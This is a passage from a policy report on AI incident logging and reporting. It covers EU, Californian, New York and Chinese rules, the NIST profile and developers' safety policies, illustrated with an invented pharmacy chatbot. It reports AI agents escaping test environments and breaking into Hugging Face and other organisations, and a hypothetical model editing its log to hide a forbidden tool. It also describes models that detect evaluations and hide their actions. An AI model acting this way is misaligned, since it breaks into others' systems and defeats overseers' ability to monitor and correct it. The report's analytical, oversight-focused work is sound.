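Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that the company extends when something needs investigating. In May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers an agreement to store nothing by default. This protects privacy well, but a deployer that signs such an agreement has to keep its own records or accept that it may never find the cause of a wrong answer.

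The conflict becomes smaller if the company sets a separate period for each kind of data. The pharmacy might choose the following:

| Data | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 30 days |
| Conversations linked to an incident or near miss | Until the record closes, plus a fixed period for appeals or legal claims |
| Versions, settings, routing and classifier scores, without the conversation | Two years |
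| Decisions, replay results and tests | As long as the product exists |

The 30-day limit should be based on evidence about when complaints arrive. If 95% arrive within three weeks of the answer, the limit leaves at least nine days to find and save the conversation in those cases. If parents often complain after two months, 30 days is too short. When staff open an incident record, the system should also automatically stop deleting related conversations, such as every answer about children's doses from the same build, so that the company doesn't destroy evidence while it investigates.

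Versions and settings are much less sensitive than conversations, and engineers can still use them to link a complaint to a change. But a user number and a series of times logged alongside them can reveal a good deal about a person. The pharmacy can remove names and addresses from the conversations it saves, ask the person who complained for permission, and replace the real question with an invented equivalent once the replays give the same result.

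### Who can read the log, and how to detect changes

Sidhu and colleagues want access to the log to depend on a person's role, and every access to be recorded. In the pharmacy, engineers could see versions, settings and error counts for every incident, but would need the commander's approval to read a conversation. The pharmacist judging the dose needs the child's age and weight but not the parent's name. The access records matter because staff may be curious about a neighbour's medicines, and a rule against looking will not stop them if nobody checks who has opened the log.

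The log should also be tamper-evident, meaning people can detect any unauthorised change. Someone who approved a risky release may later be tempted to add a warning they never gave or remove one they ignored. Staff should correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

One common way to detect changes to a log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text changes the fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if somebody alters entry 12, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. An insider could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone outside the team, such as an auditor, who can compare it with the log later.

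The company can store conversations separately and put only their fingerprints in the log, so that it can delete a conversation on schedule without breaking the chain. If the chain contained the text itself, deleting it would look like tampering. Somebody could still identify a short message by guessing a common question, calculating its fingerprint and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to each conversation before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the company deletes the number along with the conversation.

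## Reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York

The law requires companies to report some logged incidents to a regulator. The four sets of rules that matter most for generative products are Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of them would have required a report about the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose, because a pharmacist corrected it in time.

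| | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident linked to the system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Formally yes, but it may not apply to any system yet |
| Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Yes |
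| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

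### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The AI Act defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A clinic that builds a chatbot on another company's model can therefore be a provider. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applications or emergency calls, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices, but not ordinary chatbots.

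The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems only give advice. If a system ranks a heart attack as a minor emergency, the dispatcher follows the ranking and the patient dies, the provider isn't exempt from reporting the death just because a person made the final decision.

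artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the deadlines. A provider has at most two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights under EU law, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. These are outer limits. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March, the provider hears about it on 3 March and first suspects its system on 6 March. It must report immediately on 6 March, even though the 10-day limit runs until 13 March. The log therefore needs the date on which staff learned of the harm and the date on which they first suspected the system.

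The first report can be incomplete. It normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, in the country where the incident happened. If the provider also developed the underlying model, or the system is part of a very large online platform such as X, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models.

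After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. During its investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This restriction concerns investigations, and it would make little sense to leave a system hurting people until a regulator reads the notice, but the rule might still make a team hesitate to roll back a dangerous system. The team can save the complete configuration, stop the harm and notify the authority on the same day.

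It is unclear whether Article 73 has any practical effect yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus (published on EUR-Lex), which amended the Act to postpone the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products.

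However, the EU also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Act exempts most systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. A cautious provider would still report a death, because a regulator might disagree.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance for companies by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, but it does not seem to have issued a final version since. Companies need the guidance because, as DLA Piper points out, the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that under the draft, breaches of fundamental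 rights would be reportable only if they happened on a large scale. A company would then not have to report a recruitment tool that unfairly rejected one applicant, but might have to report one that unfairly rejected thousands.

### The Code of Practice and general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. The AI Act has separate rules for those with "systemic risk", meaning they are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Nemko Digital notes that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and require developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

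The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet these duties. A developer that hasn't signed it must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but has not committed to the Code's timetable. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines:

| What happened | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
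| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious physical or mental harm, breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Within 15 days |

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The five-day category covers security breaches, for which Article 73 has no separate category.

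The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that took 10 weeks to resolve would need a first report, two updates and a final report.

### California and New York

The two state laws are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" these developers must report:

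| Kind of incident | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies the weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm results from a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

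SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if it caused no harm. Developers don't have to report it if the model deceived them in a test designed to produce that behaviour. Without this exemption, they would have to report successful red-team tests, and some might run fewer tests.

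New York's RAISE Act originally had its own threshold of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final amendments replaced it with California's definition. Developers can therefore use the same test in both states, but they will have 72 hours to report in New York, compared with the usual 15 days in California. They will probably prepare both reports to meet New York's deadline.

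### What the laws cover and miss

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a parent to give a toddler too much painkiller, and the child suffers liver damage. Article 73 would not apply to an ordinary chatbot. If a company sold the chatbot as a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. The Code probably covers the injury if the underlying model has systemic risk, and gives the model's developer 15 days to report it. But the developer has to hear about the injury first, and the clinic may be the only organization that knows.

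Neither state law would cover the injury, or even the child's death, because nobody interfered with the model's weights, one injury is far below the level of a catastrophe, and a wrong answer hardly counts as a loss of control. The laws probably wouldn't cover a death like Adam Raine's either. Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI flagged his messages comes from his parents' lawsuit, not from a report to a regulator.

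Suppose a model edits its own activity log to hide its use of a forbidden tool from its developer, and nobody is hurt. The EU rules would not require a report on the deception alone, since none of the listed harms has occurred. California's SB 53 could require one if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer judges for itself.

| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice | State laws |
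|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer seriously injures one child | No | Probably | No |
| A model deceives its developer, but nobody is hurt | No | No, unless a serious breach follows | Yes, if catastrophic risk is materially greater |
| A person catches a dangerous answer in time | No | No | No |
| A sycophantic model makes many users slightly more dependent on it | No | No | No |
| A technical fault makes answers worse for weeks | No | No | No |
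| An image editor sexualises photographs of real people | Usually no | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |

The sycophancy example shows why slow harms are easy to miss. Each law covers serious events, but a slow harm might be a small change in the behaviour of millions of people. The total harm could be large even if no single user's experience is serious enough to report.

### The agents that left their test environments

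On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and behaved unexpectedly during an internal evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident the day before, in which it paused a model before release because the model had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

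OpenAI worked with Hugging Face to investigate and repair the damage. In its technical report, OpenAI promised tighter security for its research systems, better monitoring and a more centralised incident response process. It also concluded that its product safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The internal test therefore seems to have lacked a protection that users' conversations already had.

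Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned news article, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to suspend its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and review 141,006 past test runs. It found six runs with such access, across three incidents, the earliest in April. If so, Anthropic discovered the first incident about three months after it happened. A legal reporting deadline would not have helped, because such deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident.

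The state laws probably did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the breach would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. The deception category would apply only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. An AI agent can therefore break into another company without its developer having to report it to California. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows the need for stronger duties to share information.

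The EU rules fit the breach better because the Code explicitly mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

Both companies initially gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story on 14 October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies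 had changed their safety practices.

The European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 4 December. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not announced a finding against either company.

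Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during testing. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. These exemptions make sense because a developer can't find out whether a model is dangerous without testing it, and applying the full rules to every unfinished model could make safety research slower and more expensive.

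The Act's exemption for testing before release is weaker for a model already on sale, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. The exemption also excludes tests in real-world conditions. A court might not apply that exclusion because OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, although Hugging Face's servers were not a laboratory environment.

Stanciuc summarises another argument, which people familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU rules cover risks including loss of control and cyberattacks. Treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk would serve the law's purpose better, because an unreleased model can harm an outside organisation as a released one can. But a court may still reject this reading if the text of the exemption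 is clear.

If the exemption applies, a developer might avoid the duty to report because its most capable model is not yet on sale. A sensible rule would exempt events inside the test environment but require a report as soon as a model affects someone outside it. Developers could still run dangerous tests without reporting each one, and the victims and the regulator would learn about the failures that matter to them.

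### How much companies should have to report

The main argument for narrow duties is that broad ones burden companies and the authorities that read their reports. A&O Shearman warns that duties under different laws may also overlap. For example, an AI agent's break-in to a hospital's records could require reports under AI, cybersecurity and data protection laws, each with its own deadline.

Short deadlines can also produce mistaken reports. A company that has two days to report may blame the model when the cause is a faulty document search. Under Article 73, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, so it might order the wrong fix. Allowing incomplete first reports reduces this risk, but only if regulators treat early explanations as provisional.

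Broad reporting duties would capture slow harms and near misses, which current laws mostly leave out. They could also bring in information from more people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes an emergency room study in which staff reported the most new incidents, but patients and families reported others. In aviation, one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but others came through at least 10 more.

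However, requiring companies to report every near miss could backfire if they fear a fine. The same paper notes that few reporting systems combine learning with penalties. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic show the problem. Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test runs. If such a search mainly leads to a fine, the next company may decide not to search.

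But leniency alone would leave regulators dependent on what companies choose to tell them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

The best compromise is probably to use different channels for different events. Developers should have to promptly report serious injuries and agents that enter outside systems, with penalties for hiding them. They could report near misses to a separate body that cannot fine anyone, as in US aviation. For slow harms such as emotional dependence, a report about one user would reveal little, so developers could publish regular figures measured the same way each time. They might still choose flattering measures, so an outside auditor should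 be able to check the figures against a sample of conversations.

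## China's standard for generative services: a release test with pass marks

Most reporting laws apply only after an AI system has caused harm, but China also expects companies to test public generative services before release. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets pass marks for the test. In May 2026, CSET published an English translation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and government bodies. The companies' involvement probably made the test more practical, but it also means they helped set the marks their own models have to reach.

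### Filing and the standard's legal force

The binding rules are the Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室), the country's internet regulator, issued them with the approval of six other government bodies, and they have applied since 15 August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that under Article 17, providers whose models could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register them and pass a security assessment before release, a process known as filing.

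The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. If the invented pharmacy chain were Chinese, it could test its chatbot on staff without filing. It might have to file before offering the chatbot to customers, though it could argue that it doesn't need to because a chatbot about medicines doesn't shape public opinion.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so companies have no general legal duty to follow it. But the standard's introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as turning the broad goals of the Interim Measures into specific criteria. A company that ignored the standard would presumably have to convince the regulator in some other way, so it is probably harder to avoid in practice than its formal status suggests.

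The standard's main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be acceptable, but the numbers of questions, the sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals are in appendices marked "for reference". A company could therefore defend a different testing method more easily than a score below 90%.

A company remains responsible for safety after passing the test. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security warned that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. According to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the bureau also said that a company building a public service on a filed model must still register the service and assess its safety. A pharmacy offering such a service therefore could not rely on its model developer's filing.

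### The questions and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
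| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, invading privacy, using someone's likeness without permission | 20 |
| Failures in services that need extra safety | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medical, counselling or financial services | 20 |

A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text and images. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose which risks the other 870 cover. It must update the bank at least once a month. Two other banks test whether the model refuses the right questions.

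| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Safe content, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

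The question counts are all minimums, and the model has to pass every test. Using both people and software is sensible because a list of banned words won't catch a wrong drug dose, and a person who has read 900 answers may overlook an insult in the next one.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

On the full bank of 2,000 questions, a 90% pass mark allows 200 failures. If each risk has 50 questions, a model could fail every question on four risks and still pass, provided it got everything else right.

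Risks with 20 questions affect the score even less. The painkiller answer could fall under two of them: endangering someone's health and giving grossly inaccurate medical information. A health chatbot that failed all 40 questions about these two risks could still score 98%.

An image editor like Grok's could also pass. Sexualised pictures of real people could involve pornography (50 questions) and violations of a person's likeness, reputation and privacy (20 questions each). An editor that failed all 110 questions, but no others, would score 94.5%. The company could set more questions on these subjects, but the standard doesn't require it to.

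The score also gives every failure the same weight. Copying a page from a novel counts as one failure, and so does telling a parent to double a toddler's dose of medicine. A company could improve its score by fixing many minor faults while leaving a dangerous one in place.

The test can also miss occasional errors. The pharmacy chatbot gave the wrong volume in 3% of replays, so it would score about 97% even on a test made up entirely of that question. The standard doesn't require testers to ask any question more than once, and finding a much rarer error would take thousands of attempts.

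The 90% mark is stricter than it may sound because the questions concern risky subjects. A model that fails 10% of them would give harmful answers to a smaller share of ordinary questions. The sample is also large enough to measure the overall rate fairly well. A model that gave acceptable answers to 88% of all such questions would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 900 out of 1,000.

### A separate limit for each risk

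A company could fix the problem of averages by setting a limit for each risk as well as for the total. In this invented example, both models fail 100 of the 2,000 questions.

| | Questions | Failures by model A | Failures by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangering health | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Grossly inaccurate answers in medical and similar services | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| The other 29 risks | 1,960 | 98, spread evenly | 60, spread evenly |
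| Overall score | 2,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Result with a 90% pass mark for every risk | | Pass | Fail |

Both models pass the Chinese standard with the same score. Model B would fail under separate limits because of its medical answers, and the company would know which fault to fix.

Setting a separate limit for each risk requires more questions, though. With a 90% pass mark, a risk tested with 20 questions allows two failures. A model that fails 5% of the time on every risk will sometimes fail three of the 20 by chance, and this is more likely to happen at least once across 31 risks. If the company used only the minimum number of questions for each risk, that model would miss at least one limit more than 80% of the time. With 200 questions per risk, this would happen less than 5% of the time, but the bank would grow to 6,200 questions.

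A small company might not be able to check that many answers every time it changes its product. It could instead set separate limits only for the few risks that could seriously injure someone. The pharmacy could write 200 questions about children's doses and block the launch if any answer is dangerous. It could keep a single overall limit for minor faults such as rude replies.

### Testing for refusals

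A model that replied "I can't help with that" to every question would score 100% for safe content and refuse everything it was supposed to refuse. It would fail only the fourth test, which allows a model to refuse at most 5% of the questions. Without this test, a company could make a model look safer just by making it less useful.

The questions a model must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Many of these subjects are close to those of the questions it must refuse, which should discourage companies from blocking every question that contains a sensitive word. But the pass mark counts only refusals, so a model that answers a question about history with an official slogan may pass.

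The test can also miss a model that refuses everything about one subject. The bank must include at least 20 questions on each subject, which is 4% of a bank of 500. A chatbot that refused only the 20 questions about health would refuse about 12 of the 300 sampled questions, below the limit of 15. The set of questions a model must refuse has the same weakness. If 20 of 500 concern violence and pornography, a model that answers those 20 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96%, above the required 95%.

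Specialised services can adapt the test. A pharmacy could remove irrelevant subjects, such as history, from the set of questions its chatbot must answer, but it would have to add them to the set the chatbot must refuse. It could then fill the must-answer set with questions about medicines. These should include questions that sound alarming but deserve an answer, such as what to do if a child has swallowed too much syrup.

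### What to test, and when to repeat it

The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's output before any later processing. This prevents a company from hiding a dangerous model behind a filter that users may learn to get around. But users see the whole product's output, which may be safer than the model's if the filters work well, or more dangerous if another part is faulty.

A company should run the questions on both the model and the finished product, because a test of the model alone could have missed the pharmacy's faulty document search or the code update behind Grok's antisemitic posts.

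The standard also requires companies to reassess safety after "important" updates, and an assessor checks that they have a record for each one. This is useful because many of the worst faults come from updates to products that were working well. But the standard doesn't define "important". OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and routine maintenance sent many more of Anthropic's requests to the wrong servers. A company could easily have decided that neither change needed a new assessment.

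The standard's timing requirement is also weak. The Chinese text, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), places the new assessment after the update, so a company could arguably release a new version before testing it. A company that wants to use the test as a release gate should finish testing before users get the update and decide in advance which changes require the full test. These should clearly include a new model or system prompt, but not a new colour for the chat window.

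Changing the questions every month makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, but it also makes scores harder to compare. If a model scores 94% in May and 92% in June, it may have become worse, or the June questions may have been harder. The company can tell which by keeping several hundred questions the same each month and reporting the score on those separately.

### The emergency response guide

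A release test can't catch everything, so China also has a guide for what to do when a service fails. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that also oversaw the standard, released the guide on 22 September 2025, according to Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). The guide is for both providers and the government departments that handle incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. It divides the work into four phases.

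| Phase | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Writes plans for different kinds and levels of incident, forms a response team, trains staff and holds drills |
| Monitoring and early warning | Analyses data and sets up automatic alerts |
| Response | Assesses the incident, activates a plan, investigates, deals with the problem, restores the service and tests it |
| Review and improvement | Evaluates its procedures regularly, runs simulations and keeps a record of what it has learned |

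These phases closely resemble the security cycle that NIST published in 2012. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) notes that the guide takes its ten incident categories from an existing security standard, GB/T 20986-2023. They include harmful content, data security incidents and cyberattacks, so a provider can record a dangerous answer as a content incident.

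MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists the factors that determine an incident's severity: the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. There are four severity levels, which the December 2024 draft called particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*.

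Providers should report incidents at "Level 3 and above" immediately and less serious ones through a routine process. Chinese emergency rules normally use Level 1 for the most serious incidents, so immediate reporting probably covers every level except the lowest. The Western laws allow more time, between one and 15 days.

The grading suits a large outage or data theft better than harm to one person. If a small pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose that puts a child in hospital, the incident could be graded at the lowest level, because the service may not be nationally important, the business may lose little money and the harm to society may look small. A company using this scale should add a rule that any serious injury, or near miss that could have caused one, gets a high rating regardless of the business losses.

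The guide and the standard work better together because, after an incident, the response team can add the question that caused it to the question bank at the next monthly update. The combination may also spread beyond China. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) shows that China's industry ministry is helping to draft an international guideline on security incidents in generative AI services.

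### Political speech

Many of the listed risks, such as discrimination, privacy violations and the promotion of terrorism, would be familiar anywhere, while others concern protecting the Chinese state. In its note on the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2024 draft, CSET wrote that the standard mainly aimed to prevent content "the Communist Party finds objectionable", including pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

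The standard requires more test questions about political risks than about risks to health. A company must write at least 50 questions about harming national interests or the national image, but only 20 about endangering a person's physical or mental health. A model could therefore lose more points for criticising the government than for giving dangerous medical advice. Criticism of a government isn't an AI harm, and a model that suppresses it deprives users of information they may need.

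This objection to the list of risks is serious, but it doesn't apply to the testing method. A company outside China could keep the question banks, the random samples and the limit on refusals, and replace the political risks with ones that matter to its users. The pharmacy might test for wrong doses, dangerous drug combinations and failure to recognise an emergency.

### Enforcement and missing risks

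CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because competition among Chinese AI companies is fierce and new models appear quickly. A company that releases a new version every few weeks may be tempted to classify most of its updates as unimportant. The standard also doesn't specify how difficult the test questions should be, so a company that writes its own could make them easy.

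There is some evidence of enforcement. In 2026 the police inspected AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. The Ministry of Public Security found that most operators still concentrated on stopping models from producing the wrong content and lacked verifiable control over how people used the outputs and data. It also described companies leaving security equipment unused and not following rules they had announced. These findings support the translators' doubts.

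The ministry warned that if a company can't prove it followed a rule, inspectors may treat the rule itself as evidence of poor management. For a release test, that proof would include the questions, the model's answers, the names of the people who judged them and the exact model version tested. An inspector could then repeat part of the test instead of relying on the company's summary.

Zhang and colleagues point out that China's current rules focus more on content and security than on catastrophic risks. They recommend that regulators also require tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or escaping human control. None of the 31 risks directly covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so an agent could answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still do this.

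TC260's newer *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, does discuss these dangers. It includes a section on AI agents and cites reports of models that broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems. It also describes models that noticed they were being evaluated and hid what they had done to get a better result. Such a model's high score on a bank of obvious test questions could reveal little about how it behaves with users. Questions taken from real conversations, like those in OpenAI's simulated deployments, would probably be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

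## The NIST profile and developers' own rules: what a release gate should require

China's standard sets pass marks for a release test, while its closest US equivalent lets companies set their own. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024, AI 600-1) is a voluntary profile for generative AI. It lists suggested actions, and each company chooses the ones that suit its product. A company can use the profile to design a release gate, a decision point that a product or update may pass only if it meets stated conditions and a named person approves.

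### Testing and disclosure in the NIST profile

Under the profile, companies should set minimum performance thresholds and use them to decide whether to release a system. Testers should give their results to the people who can approve the release. When OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the people who approved it may never have read their testers' most specific objections. A company should also plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and write down in advance what would justify switching it off.

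Because the profile sets no numerical thresholds, it works as well for an image editor as for a pharmacy chatbot. It also lets a company under pressure choose a threshold that its product already meets.

NIST warns that current tests before release "may be inadequate, non-systematically applied" or poorly matched to how people will use the system. For example, a model that passes a professional licensing exam may still do the job unreliably. A chatbot could pass a pharmacist's exam in which every question states the strength of the syrup, then fail when a parent asks about a dose without mentioning the strength. NIST also wants companies to list the risks they can't measure and explain why they can't.

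NIST defines an incident much as the OECD does, but includes events in which an AI system only contributes to harm, and explicitly counts harm to mental health. It suggests that an incident report include at least nine fields, such as the date, a description and the people affected. None covers severity or cause, so a company would have to add both. When NIST published the profile in July 2024, no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. The EU and California have since created some.

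NIST's later work deals with what happens after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with experts from government, industry and universities. Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines, were often unclear about what to monitor, and didn't always know what to do when a monitor found something odd. How people and AI systems affect each other came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. A company that expects monitoring to catch whatever its tests miss is therefore relying on a still-immature practice.

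### What the large developers' rules cover

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies explain how a company decides whether a very powerful model is safe enough to develop and release, and they mostly deal with catastrophes.

| Developer | What stops a release | Who decides | Harms covered |
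|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Remaining risk above an acceptable level | The company, on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Anthropic | Originally, a lack of adequate safeguards; the current policy centres on risk reports | The company, with outside reviewers for risk reports | Catastrophic risks |
| Google DeepMind | No approved safety case | An internal governance body | Severe risks |
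| Microsoft | A risk it can't sufficiently reduce | Executives responsible for AI governance | Weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bars the company from deploying a model unless safeguards reduce its remaining risk to an acceptable level. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it may treat the model as though it has. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which is good practice for any company.

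Developers who find a dangerous capability in a model usually strengthen its safeguards rather than cancel the launch. In September 2026 OpenAI found that its Astra model could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and releasing it required stronger safeguards.

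OpenAI has also changed its rules. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had once promised not to release any model above "medium risk". In April 2025 it decided that it could release "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that another revision was under way that August.

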